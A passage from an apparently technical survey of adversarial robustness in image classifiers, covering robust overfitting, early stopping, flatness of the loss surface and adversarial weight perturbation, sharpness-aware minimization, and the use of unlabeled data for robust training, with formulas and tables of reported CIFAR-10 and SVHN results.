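On SVHN and CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so standard accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The ImageNet result is harder to interpret because Rice and colleagues continued training a network that others had released, its robust accuracy varied by about nine points over the last five epochs, and its standard accuracy fell sharply too.

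The learning-rate schedule affects when the decline starts but does not cause it. Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules on CIFAR-10. Robust overfitting occurred with all four, and none reached as high a peak as the stepwise schedule. On SVHN, where training started at a tenth of the usual learning rate, the decline began before the first learning-rate cut.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which saves the network as it was at its best epoch. Choosing that epoch using test images would bias the test accuracy, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to choose it. A ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, then reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% at the epoch that did best on the test set.

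Early stopping also changed the ranking of training methods. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the original and attacked images. With early stopping, ordinary adversarial training reached 57.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES with the same architecture and attack. The TRADES figure, which had looked like a clear advance on ordinary adversarial training, also came from an early checkpoint. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all recent algorithms.

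That conclusion applied to the methods of 2020. The leading CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench are now far more robust than any network trained with those methods and early stopping alone. But robust overfitting still occurs. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and found that robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108.

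### Hard examples and memorized labels

One explanation is that the training labels are overconfident for some images. A label normally assigns all the probability to one class, and adversarial training pushes the network to make that prediction for every allowed perturbation of the image. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that this is unreasonable for an image near the boundary between two classes, even if its label is correct. On their account, the network first learns the easier images, then memorizes the overconfident labels of the hard ones and becomes less robust on new images.

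Dong and colleagues trained two networks from different random starting points and found that largely the same images were hard for both. The rank correlation between the networks' losses on the training images was 0.85, so the difficulty lies mostly in the data. They then tried to prevent the memorization by keeping a running average of the network's predictions for each training image and penalizing departures from it. Without the penalty, the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell 7.7 points between the best and final epochs. With it, the drop was 1.0 point, and the best robust accuracy rose from 52.6% to 55.8%. Under AutoAttack, final accuracy rose from 41.8% to 49.6%. A less confident training target therefore helps, though these results do not prove that it helps for the reason they give.

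Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the role of hard images more directly in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training, then removed either the hardest or the easiest 10,000.

| Training images | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 49.71% |
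| Without the 10,000 hardest | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the training set improved robustness by 1.6 points but lowered standard accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing more than that reduced the benefit. The gain is modest, but it shows that the number of training images is a crude measure of how much a network can learn from them.

Other experiments in the paper suggest why the hard images contribute so little. A network adversarially trained on the full dataset could reach 100% robust accuracy on the hardest 5,000 images, whereas one trained without them scored 0% on them. The 0% is less surprising given that Lee and colleagues selected these images for being difficult to classify. Comparing two training sets of 10,000 images is more informative. Normal training on the hardest 10,000 gave 77.6% standard accuracy, almost as high as the 78.5% from the easiest 10,000. Adversarial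 training on the hard set gave only 8.7% robust accuracy, compared with 39.6% from the easy set. The hard images are therefore useful for normal training, but adversarial training can learn almost nothing from them alone.

Mislabeled images do not seem to be the main problem. When Lee and colleagues gave the hardest 5,000 images random labels, robust test accuracy hardly changed. If wrong labels among the hard images caused most of the damage, adding thousands more should have lowered it noticeably.

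A simple linear model shows how memorization can reduce robust accuracy without affecting standard accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' version, normal examples have a robust coordinate with mean $\eta y$ and unit noise. Hard examples lack this signal, but have another coordinate that lets the classifier memorize them. This second coordinate is zero in normal examples. With $m$ normal and $n$ hard training examples, the weights on the two coordinates are in the ratio $m$ to $n$, and the other weights are zero. On a fresh normal example, an ℓ∞ adversary can attack both coordinates, so with no bias term,

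$$\text{standard accuracy}=\Phi(\eta),\qquad \text{robust accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\eta-\varepsilon-\varepsilon\,\frac{n}{m}\right).$$

For $\eta=3$ and $\varepsilon=1$, robust accuracy is 97.7% without hard examples and 96.0% when they make up a fifth of the training set. Standard accuracy is 99.9% in both cases. The paper's formula leaves out the attack on the memorization coordinate. Without that attack or a bias term, hard examples would have no effect on normal ones. As in the Gaussian model, the classifier puts weight on something useless for new inputs, and the adversary exploits it. The model assumes that hard examples contain no robust signal, so it illustrates the mechanism but can't show that image networks work this way.

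Trained networks show a similar pattern. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares networks at their best and last checkpoints. The networks lose robustness on some test images between the two, but still classify the unmodified images correctly. The paper attributes this to fitting noise in the training data.

Wei and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which networks lose features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise a car image's score for "truck", which increases the training loss. Once that loss is low, the easiest way to lower it further may be to rely less on wheels and more on features found only in cars. They tested this by measuring which internal features supported each class and how similar these were between classes. The similarity rose until the most robust checkpoint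 and then fell.

These measurements fit the hypothesis, but the loss of shared features could be a side effect of memorization. Softer labels reduce robust overfitting, as both explanations predict. Both also predict less overfitting at small perturbation budgets, which Dong and colleagues and Wei and colleagues found. A shortage of data would also lead to less overfitting at small budgets, since in the Gaussian model the number of samples needed for robustness grows with $\varepsilon^2$.

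### Complicated boundaries and unstable gradients

A normally trained network only has to put each training image on the correct side of its decision boundary. Adversarial training requires every allowed perturbation of the image to be on that side too, which can force the boundary into a more complicated shape. Dong and colleagues tested whether networks have the capacity for this by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. A wide residual network trained with TRADES still reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, which shows that networks can memorize a boundary unrelated to the real classes.

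It is harder to show that a complicated boundary causes poor robustness on new images. Dong and colleagues tested whether several measures of complexity predicted the robust generalization gap. Two measures based on the size of the weights and one based on how sharply the loss curves as the input changes did not predict it reliably. By these measures, some networks trained on random labels even looked simpler than networks trained on the true ones. A measure of flatness predicted the gap better than these three did.

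Network size is not a good predictor either. Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their CIFAR-10 network and found that its best robust accuracy rose from 56.8% to 58.2% and its final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%. The larger network still overfitted, but it should have done worse than the smaller one if excess capacity were the main problem.

Instability in the min-max optimization is another possible cause. When the weights change slightly, the worst perturbation of an image can change abruptly, and the gradient for the next update changes with it. Dong and colleagues proved that if the gradient of the ordinary loss changes by at most $K$ times the size of an input perturbation, a small change in the weights can alter the adversarial gradient by at most $2\varepsilon K$ more than it alters the ordinary one. In their measurements, gradients were less stable in ordinary adversarial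 training than in TRADES.

This instability kept ordinary adversarial training from fitting random labels, although TRADES could fit them. Training also succeeded when Dong and colleagues started with the non-adversarial loss and gradually replaced it with the adversarial loss. Robust overfitting is a different problem, because it happens when a network fits its training set too well. TRADES also overfits, despite its more stable gradients. In Rice and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy fell from 55.0% at its best epoch to 49.4% at the end. Unstable gradients may make robust overfitting worse, but they cannot be the whole explanation.

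None of these accounts is generally accepted. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists current theories based on what networks can represent, how training develops, and how much the trained network depends on individual examples. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) studies training against the worst data distribution within a small distance of the training set, instead of attacking each image separately. This method also overfits, which the paper attributes mainly to ignoring the error in estimating a distribution from a finite sample.

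### What the gap measures

The robust generalization gap can change greatly while the data stay the same. Rice and colleagues closed it completely on CIFAR-10 with a strong penalty on the size of the weights, but the final test accuracy was worse than with a weaker penalty. Early stopping also narrows the gap, partly because the network has not yet fitted the training set as closely. The task's robust sample complexity was the same in all these runs, because neither the data distribution nor the perturbation budget had changed.

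One would still expect too little data to produce a large gap. With enough images, the network could no longer memorize them all, so its training and test accuracy would have to move closer together. But the size of the gap does not determine the accuracy at which they would meet. With more data, a network with 100% robust training accuracy and 47% robust test accuracy might approach 90% on both, or it might approach only 55%, in which case the extra data would hardly help.

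Large gaps are also compatible with Hanneke and Shaeiri's worst-case bound, because the bound applies to a vote among many classifiers and each of these gaps was measured on a single network. Current gaps are hard to compare because leaderboards rank models by test accuracy and recent papers rarely report robust training accuracy with it.

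## Flat minima and robust generalization

Some researchers explain the robust generalization gap by the shape of the loss around the weights that training finds. A minimum is sharp if a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply, and flat if the loss stays low over a wide region. Flat minima might generalize better because the loss on test images is a slightly shifted version of the loss on training images, and a small shift matters little at a flat minimum but can raise the loss a lot at a sharp one. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber searched for flat minima in normal training in the 1990s.

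### The loss surface under attack

Let $A(\theta)$ be the average adversarial loss of a network with weights $\theta$. The adversarial weight loss landscape shows how this loss changes as the weights move a distance $\alpha$ in some direction $d$:

$$g(\alpha)=A(\theta+\alpha d)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+\alpha d,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i).$$

The maximum depends on the moved weights, so each point on the curve needs a new attack. A faster method attacks the images once, at $\theta$, and reuses the perturbed images at every other point. This underestimates the loss, because the worst images for one network are usually not the worst for another.

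For example, suppose a linear classifier has weights $(1, 0.1)$, the input is $(1,1)$ with label $+1$, and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The worst attack changes the input to $(0.5,0.5)$. If the second weight moves to $-0.5$, the margin on that stored attacked input is $0.5-0.25=0.25$, so the classifier still seems robust. But a new attack would raise the second coordinate to $1.5$ instead of lowering it, giving a margin of $0.5-0.75=-0.25$.

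Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, found a link between flatness and generalization when they recomputed the attack at every point on the loss surface. Two earlier studies had reused stored adversarial images and found no clear link. Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. The surface stayed flat until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, then grew sharper as the generalization gap widened. By the end, robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images. They saw the same pattern on SVHN and CIFAR-100, with larger networks and with an ℓ2 budget.

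Of the training methods compared, early stopping gave the flattest loss surface and the smallest gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. It didn't give the highest robust test accuracy, because the network had reached only about 60% robust accuracy on its training images. A flat surface can keep test accuracy close to training accuracy without making either high.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

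Wu and colleagues then trained networks to have flat surfaces. Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), minimizes the adversarial loss at the worst weights near the current ones. The weight perturbation $v$ has a separate budget in each layer $l$, proportional to the size of that layer's weights: $\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|$. For each batch of images, the algorithm does the following:

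1. Attack the images with PGD.
2. Keep the attacked images fixed and take one gradient step on the weights in the direction that raises the batch's average loss, staying within the budget for each layer.
3. Compute the training gradient at the perturbed weights.
4. Remove the weight perturbation and apply that gradient to the original weights.

With $\gamma$ at 0.5% or 1%, AWP adds about 8% to the training time. On CIFAR-10, it raised a ResNet-18's best robust accuracy against 20-step PGD from 52.8% to 55.4%, and its final robust accuracy from 44.4% to 54.7%. Standard accuracy at the best epoch fell from 85.6% to 82.0%. Under AutoAttack, a wide residual network improved from 52.6% to 54.0%, and from 53.1% to 56.2% when both versions used TRADES. AWP therefore removed most of the robust overfitting but had a much smaller effect on the best robust accuracy.

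In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) trained networks with several weight budgets. In their AutoAttack evaluation on 1,000 test and 1,000 training images, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) narrowed the gap between training and test robustness.

| Weight budget γ | Robust accuracy: training / test | Gap | Robust test accuracy with early stopping |
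|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% / 37.2% | 52.1 points | 45.4% |
| 0.1% | 81.7% / 41.3% | 40.4 points | 45.4% |
| 0.5% | 68.2% / 45.0% | 23.2 points | 46.7% |
| 1% | 56.9% / 45.7% | 11.2 points | 46.4% |

The largest budget narrowed the gap by 41 points, but 32 came from lower training accuracy and only about 9 from higher test accuracy. With early stopping, the four networks are within 1.3 points of each other, which could easily be chance with 1,000 test images. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise attributes AWP's gains mainly to suppressing robust overfitting. It also found that large weight perturbations reduce the best robust accuracy, probably because the network must use capacity to resist them.

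### Flatness across 82 networks

Wu and colleagues judged flatness from plots. Stutz and colleagues measured it, using the adversarial loss on test images for $A$ and a relative weight budget $\xi$ in every layer:

$$F_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb E_v\big[A(\theta+v)\big]-A(\theta),\qquad F_{\max}=\max_v A(\theta+v)-A(\theta),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\xi\|\theta_l\|.$$

Lower values mean a flatter loss surface. The average-case measure $F_{\text{avg}}$ uses ten random weight perturbations with $\xi=0.5$, so they can be half as large as the weights. For the worst-case measure $F_{\max}$, PGD searches for the weight and image perturbations together. This measure limits the weight perturbations to a fraction of a percent of the weights' size, because the loss rises quickly in the worst direction.

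The study compared 74 CIFAR-10 networks of its own, many of them variants of the same method, and eight from RobustBench. The adversarial loss on test images had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness under attack and 0.54 with worst-case flatness under attack. Its correlation with average-case flatness of the ordinary loss was only 0.27, so that measure is a poor substitute.

Test loss differs from both the generalization gap and robust accuracy, however. Flatness is a better guide to how much a network has overfitted than to how robust it is. Across the 19 training methods in Stutz and colleagues' main table, average-case flatness has a correlation of about 0.86 with the gap in robust accuracy, but only 0.66 with robust test error.

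The eight RobustBench networks, which their developers had trained with early stopping, support this reading. As a group, they were flatter and more robust than the other 74. Within the group, though, the most robust network, with 59.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, was the least flat by the average-case measure, at 0.70. The flattest, at 0.08, had 54.2% robust accuracy. The eight networks are too few, and their architectures and training data too varied, to show that the relationship reverses, but there is no sign among them that flatness predicts robustness once early stopping has limited overfitting.

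### Changing sharpness without changing the network

In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out that some measures of flatness change when a network's weights are rescaled, even if its output stays the same. This can happen with ReLU units, which return $\max(0,t)$ for an input $t$. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged.

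Suppose a network with one hidden unit computes $b\max(0,ax)$. Network P has $a=1$ and $b=1$, and network Q has $a=10$ and $b=0.1$. They give the same output for every input, so they are equally robust. For an input of 2 with label $+1$ and an attack budget of 0.5, the strongest attack lowers the input to 1.5. Both networks have a margin of 1.5 and a logistic loss of $\ln(1+e^{-1.5})=0.201$ on the attacked input.

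| Change to the second-layer weight | Loss of P | Loss of Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Lower it by 0.05 | 0.216 | 0.387 |
| Lower it by 5% | 0.216 | 0.216 |

Changing the weight by a fixed 0.05 makes Q look 13 times as sharp as P, but changing it in proportion to its size makes them look equally sharp.

Rescaling the weights also changes measured sharpness in full-size networks. Stutz and colleagues doubled the convolutional weights of an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which hardly affects its predictions because normalization layers cancel the change. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, a common measure of how sharply the loss curves, fell from 1990 to 505. Halving the weights raised it to 7936. Their own flatness measures changed much less. The worst-case measure stayed between 6.48 and 6.50, and the average-case measure between 1.21 and 1.36.

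Rescaling whole layers does not change flatness measures whose perturbation budget is set relative to the size of each layer's weights, but it does change Hessian eigenvalues and measures that use weight noise of a fixed size. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) rejects Hessian measures partly for this reason, and also because they generally keep the adversarial examples fixed. Fixed-size measures are still in use. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) reports that a more robust training method gives a flatter loss surface, but it plots the loss along directions of unit length, so differences in the size of the weights could affect the comparison.

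Layer-wise budgets do not fully solve the problem, since one can also rescale a single hidden unit. Suppose two units each have an outgoing weight of 1. A budget of 10% of the layer's norm can change either weight by about 14%. Rescaling the first unit can reduce its outgoing weight to 0.1 without changing the function, but the same 10% budget can then reduce that weight to zero. A separate budget for each weight, proportional to its size, avoids this.

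Another measure, relative flatness, multiplies the curvature of the loss by the scale of the layer. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) shows that the exact version is unchanged by rescaling, but the approximation used in practice is not. A recent robustness certificate, which is meant to guarantee that no attack below a certain size succeeds, is based on that approximation.

A network's confidence also affects flatness. Shrinking all of its output scores towards zero leaves its predicted labels unchanged but makes the loss nearly constant, and therefore flat. This may explain the RobustBench network's value of 0.08. The network classified 85% of unmodified test images correctly, but its average loss on them was 1.84, so it assigned little probability to the correct labels. None of the relative budgets corrects for the effect of confidence.

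### Whether flatness is the cause

The correlation between flatness and robustness could arise because both depend on how closely a network fits its training set. AWP provides better evidence that flatness causes robustness because it changes the weights specifically to make the loss surface flatter. But it also makes the network fit the training images less closely, which early stopping does without perturbing the weights.

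Some of Stutz and colleagues' networks do not fit a simple account in which flatter minima cause better robustness. Training with batches of 8 images instead of 128 gave a sharper minimum by both measures, yet raised final robust accuracy from 37.2% to 41.8%. Label smoothing, which spreads a little of each label's probability over the other classes, nearly halved average-case sharpness but raised robust accuracy by only 1.6 points.

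Wu and colleagues also argue from a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average robust test error of a network with random noise in its weights. The bound is the sum of the average robust training error under the same noise and a term that grows as the noise gets smaller relative to the weights. They treat this term as a constant and conclude that flatness controls the robust generalization gap. But for a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, 50,000 training images and noise half as large as the weights, the term is above 80. Error rates never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case.

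Research on standard accuracy also gives reason for caution. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and none predicted generalization reliably across all the training settings. *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of such measures, argues that it is hard to tell whether a measure reflects a cause unless it stays the same under changes, such as rescaling, that don't affect the network's function. These findings may not carry over to robust accuracy, where Stutz and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation. However, their networks all used the same dataset and, apart from the eight from RobustBench, the same architecture.

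### Sharpness-aware training without an attack

If flatness itself produces robustness, seeking a flat minimum on ordinary images might also help. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does this by perturbing the weights, as AWP does, but not the images. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, tested its effect on robustness. They reason that when a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, perturbing either one changes the product $Wx$. Later layers that learn to tolerate changes in $Wx$ caused by perturbing $W$ may therefore also tolerate those caused by perturbing $x$.

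In a simple linear model, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and adversarial training both shift weight towards features that an adversary can't reverse, but by very different amounts. With a weight perturbation of size $r$, SAM multiplies the relative weight on those features by about $1+\tfrac23r^2$, an increase of less than 1% for $r=0.1$. Adversarial training doubles that relative weight when the adversary's budget is half the size of the signal in the other features.

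The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack had an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, a quarter of the usual one.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (stochastic gradient descent) | 94.5% | 31.7% |
| SAM, perturbation size 0.1 | 95.4% | 43.6% |
| SAM, perturbation size 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% |

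SAM gives some robustness to weak attacks without lowering standard accuracy, but much less than adversarial training does. The gain also depends on the baseline optimizer and the architecture. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues report that SAM raised robust accuracy from 3.4% to 25.4%, but the 3.4% is for the Adam optimizer, and ordinary gradient descent reached 11.4%. On a wide residual network, SAM raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 2.4 points, from 39.6% to 42.0%.

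Their main image-classification tests do not include the usual attack budgets. SAM's best result in the table falls from 94.7% accuracy without an attack to 51.8% at a quarter of the usual ℓ2 budget, so little robustness would probably remain at the full budget.

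## Why unlabeled data can replace labels

Early stopping and weight perturbation are ways to get more robustness from a fixed training set. An alternative is to enlarge the training set, but labels are usually the expensive part, because images are easy to collect by the million while people have to annotate them. In 2019, four groups independently argued that extra images help robust training almost as much without labels as with them.

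### Splitting robust error in two

Call a classifier $f$ unstable at an input $x$ if some allowed perturbation changes its prediction. If $f$ mislabels a perturbed input, then either it had already mislabeled the original or the perturbation changed its prediction. Therefore

$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\underbrace{\Pr[f(x)\ne y]}_{\text{standard error}}\;+\;\underbrace{\Pr[\exists\,\delta\in S:\ f(x+\delta)\ne f(x)]}_{\text{instability}}.$$

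The second term does not contain the correct label $y$, so a learner can use unlabeled inputs to estimate instability and train to reduce it.

The bound is loose because it counts an input twice if $f$ mislabels it and is also unstable there. Counting such inputs once gives the exact robust error, which is the standard error plus the share of inputs that $f$ classifies correctly but not stably. The overcount is at most the standard error. Robust error is also at least as large as instability, because if a perturbation can change the prediction, at least one of the two predictions is wrong. Someone with a reliable attack and no labels can therefore determine robust error to within the standard error.

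The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a standard error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2%. The difference, 41.5 points, comes from images that it classified correctly before an attack but not after. Its instability, the share of images whose predicted label an attack can change, is therefore between 41.5% and 54.2%. Adding the standard error gives an upper bound on robust error of between 54.2% and 66.9%.

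A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable, so labels are still needed to rule out classifiers that are stable but inaccurate. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) combines the decomposition with a textbook bound on standard error, which requires as many labels as ordinary learning. However, the theorem uses instability over the whole distribution and does not give the number of unlabeled inputs needed to make that instability small.

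The number of unlabeled inputs needed can be very large. In Prach and Lampert's coin-flip data, the faint last coordinate gives perfect pseudo-labels for any number of inputs, but the learner still has to see nearly every combination of flips. With $d=17$, covering 99% of the combinations takes about 300,000 inputs. A learner with labelled data can always discard the labels, so any lower bound on the number of labelled examples, including the one for the Gaussian model, also applies to the total number of inputs, labelled or not.

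### Self-training in the Gaussian model

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the Gaussian model almost all of the extra data can be unlabeled. With the class centres written as $\pm\mu$, their learner uses self-training:

1. Average the vectors $y_ix_i$ over the labelled examples to get a first set of weights, $w_1$.
2. Give each unlabeled input $\tilde x$ the pseudo-label $\tilde y=\mathrm{sign}\langle w_1,\tilde x\rangle$.
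3. Average the vectors $\tilde y\tilde x$ over the unlabeled inputs and use the result as the final weights.

An unlabeled input is $\tilde x=y\mu+\sigma g$, where $y$ is its unknown label and $g$ is standard normal noise. Multiplying it by its pseudo-label $\tilde y$ gives $\tilde y\tilde x=(\tilde yy)\mu+\sigma\tilde yg$, where $\tilde yy$ is $+1$ if the pseudo-label is right and $-1$ if it is wrong. If a share $q$ of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the average of these products is close to $(1-2q)\mu$ plus noise, or $\mu/3$ plus noise when $q=1/3$. Scaling down $\mu$ does no harm in itself, because a linear classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of its weights. But the noise does not shrink with $\mu$, so the learner needs about $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many inputs as it would with correct labels, or nine times as many when $q=1/3$.

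Wrong pseudo-labels also turn the estimate slightly. The learner chose $\tilde y$ by looking at $\tilde x$ along the direction of $w_1$, so noise that pushed an input to the positive side also earned it a positive pseudo-label. That part of the noise does not average out. In the other $d-1$ directions, the noise is independent of the pseudo-label and does. With unlimited unlabeled data, the final weights converge to

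$$(1-2q)\,\mu\;+\;2\sigma\,\varphi(m/\sigma)\,u,$$

where $u$ is the unit vector along $w_1$, $m=\langle u,\mu\rangle$ and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The second vector is never longer than $0.8\sigma$, while $\mu$ has length $\sqrt d$.

In the earlier worked example, where $\sigma\approx63$, training on a single labelled example makes 0.6% of the pseudo-labels wrong. The final weights then have a component of length 9,900 along $\mu$ and one of length 2 along $w_1$. One labelled example and about 850 unlabeled inputs can therefore replace 830 labelled examples.

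The theorem of Carmon and colleagues sets $n_0=\sigma^4/d$, which is roughly the number of labels needed to get the standard error down to one third. It assumes $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$ and that $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ exceeds some constant, which the theorem leaves unspecified. For an expected robust error of at most 0.1%, the sufficient numbers are:

| | Labelled examples | Unlabeled inputs |
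|---|---|---|
| Labels only | $4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0d}$ | none |
| Self-training | $n_0$ | $288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0d}$ |

Self-training needs 72 times as many inputs by this count, but most of that factor comes from the proof. The proof allows $1-2q$ to be as low as $\tfrac16$, which multiplies the count by 36, and a cautious bound on the noise doubles that. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) proved a similar result at Schmidt and colleagues' lower noise level, where one label and on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabeled inputs give at most 1% robust error.

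### When the first classifier is poor or the classes overlap

The first classifier matters more when there is more noise. In the table, $d=10^8$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and the mean of all ones are unchanged, but $\sigma$ rises to 1,000. Without unlabeled data, the sample-mean classifier needs about 690,000 labels to reach 1% robust error.

| Labels | Wrong pseudo-labels | Unlabeled inputs needed for 1% robust error |
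|---|---|---|
| 57,000 | 1% | 720,000 |
| 10,000 | 16% | 1.5 million |
| 2,000 | 33% | 5.9 million |
| 100 | 46% | 325 million |
| 50 | 47% | no number is enough |

Trading labels for unlabeled inputs is worthwhile down to a few thousand labels, if inputs are easy to collect. With 2,000 labels, the learner uses 345 times fewer labels and about nine times more inputs. With 50 labels, the part of the final weights along $w_1$ is longer than the part along $\mu$, so the final classifier repeats too many of the first classifier's mistakes, however much unlabeled data it uses. A second round of pseudo-labels from the improved classifier would fix this. Carmon and colleagues note that their procedure already resembles two steps of the EM algorithm, which alternates between guessing labels and re-estimating the class centres.

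Overlapping classes weaken self-training even when labels are fairly plentiful. Suppose $\|\mu\|_2=\sigma$, so the best possible classifier gets 16% of inputs wrong, and the first classifier points 60 degrees away from $\mu$. One round with unlimited unlabeled data reduces the angle only to about 40 degrees, and a second round reduces it to about 20. If each class mean were ten standard deviations from the midpoint instead of one, a single round would bring the angle practically to zero.

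The Gaussian model also suits self-training because, as Carmon and colleagues point out, a sufficiently accurate classifier in their setting is necessarily robust. Finding the direction of $\mu$ therefore gives both accuracy and robustness. This fails in the example of a mean with one large coordinate and a hundred small ones, where using $\mu$ as the weights gives 24% robust error. Unlabeled data can still help estimate $\mu$, but the learner must then apply the robust rule of Bhagoji and colleagues to the estimate.

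### One label and the direction of greatest variation

Zhai and colleagues use their labelled data differently. Their learner starts with the unlabeled inputs and finds the unit vector $v$ that maximizes the sum of $\langle v,\tilde x\rangle^2$, which is the first step of principal component analysis (PCA). For a fixed $v$, the expected value of each term is

$$\langle v,\mu\rangle^2+\sigma^2.$$

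This is largest when $v$ points along $\mu$ or directly away from it. Squaring removes the sign, so the unlabeled data cannot determine which of the two directions corresponds to the positive class. The learner uses one labeled example to choose between them, keeping $v$ if it classifies the example correctly and flipping it otherwise.

Zhai and colleagues proved that this gives at most 1% robust error, with high probability, for budgets up to $\tfrac12$, noise $\sigma$ of order $d^{1/4}$ and order $d$ unlabeled inputs. That is far more inputs than the order $\sqrt d$ for self-training, but the difference probably comes from the proof. Their key lemma assumes more inputs than dimensions, yet the part of its error bound that depends on the number of inputs $n$ is about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, which is already small once $n$ is well above $\sigma^2$, or order $\sqrt d$.

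PCA does not need a first classifier that is better than chance. At $\sigma=1{,}000$, a classifier trained on one label gets 49.6% of its pseudo-labels wrong, and one round of self-training fails. If PCA has found the right line, the same single label is almost always enough to tell which end of the line belongs to which class. But PCA assumes that the difference between the classes is the largest source of variation in the data. Photographs of cats and dogs probably vary more in overall brightness than in whatever separates the two animals, in which case PCA would find the variation in brightness instead of the difference between the classes.

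### Fixed pseudo-labels or consistent predictions

Uesato and colleagues proposed two ways to train a network on unlabeled images. The first works like self-training. They train a classifier normally on the labelled images, let it assign a fixed pseudo-label $\hat y(x)$ to every unlabeled one, and then run adversarial training against those labels:

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,-\log p_\theta\big(\hat y(x)\mid x+\delta\big)\Big].$$

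The other objective only asks the network to make the same prediction on an image before and after the attack:

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,D\big(p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the network's probability for each class, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The consistency objective is a smooth version of the instability term. The bar on $\bar\theta$ means that training treats the prediction on the original image as a constant. When Uesato and colleagues did not hold that prediction constant and used no fixed pseudo-labels either, the network became the stable but useless classifier that the decomposition permits. It learned to give every class equal probability on the unlabeled images, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance.

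Adding the two objectives together gave the best results. With fixed pseudo-labels alone, the network reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy, but with both objectives it stayed below 80%, so the consistency term also seems to limit overfitting.

Carmon and colleagues' robust self-training is nearly the same as the fixed-label method, but it uses the TRADES loss. They also tried a pure consistency objective, but with 500,000 extra images from another source it reached only 56.5% robust accuracy, compared with 62.5% for fixed pseudo-labels. One explanation they offer is that a robust network never becomes very accurate on ordinary images, so its own predictions are poor targets.

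Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, started from distributionally robust optimization, which trains against the worst nearby data distribution. Their method gives an unlabeled image a soft label, such as 70% cat and 30% dog, based on the adversarial loss, so that it doesn't commit to a single pseudo-label that may be wrong. They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN with some training labels removed. Carmon and colleagues note that it did not improve on the best robust accuracy of the time.

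### Removing labels from CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The cleanest test is to hide most of the labels in a labeled dataset and measure how much robustness is lost. The unlabeled inputs then come from the same distribution as the labeled ones, and training on all the labels gives a direct comparison. The table shows the robust accuracies from 2019.

| Experiment | Labelled / unlabeled images | Labels only | With unlabeled images | Same images, all labelled |
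|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4,000 / 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Uesato and colleagues, SVHN | 1,000 / 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN | 73,000 / 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
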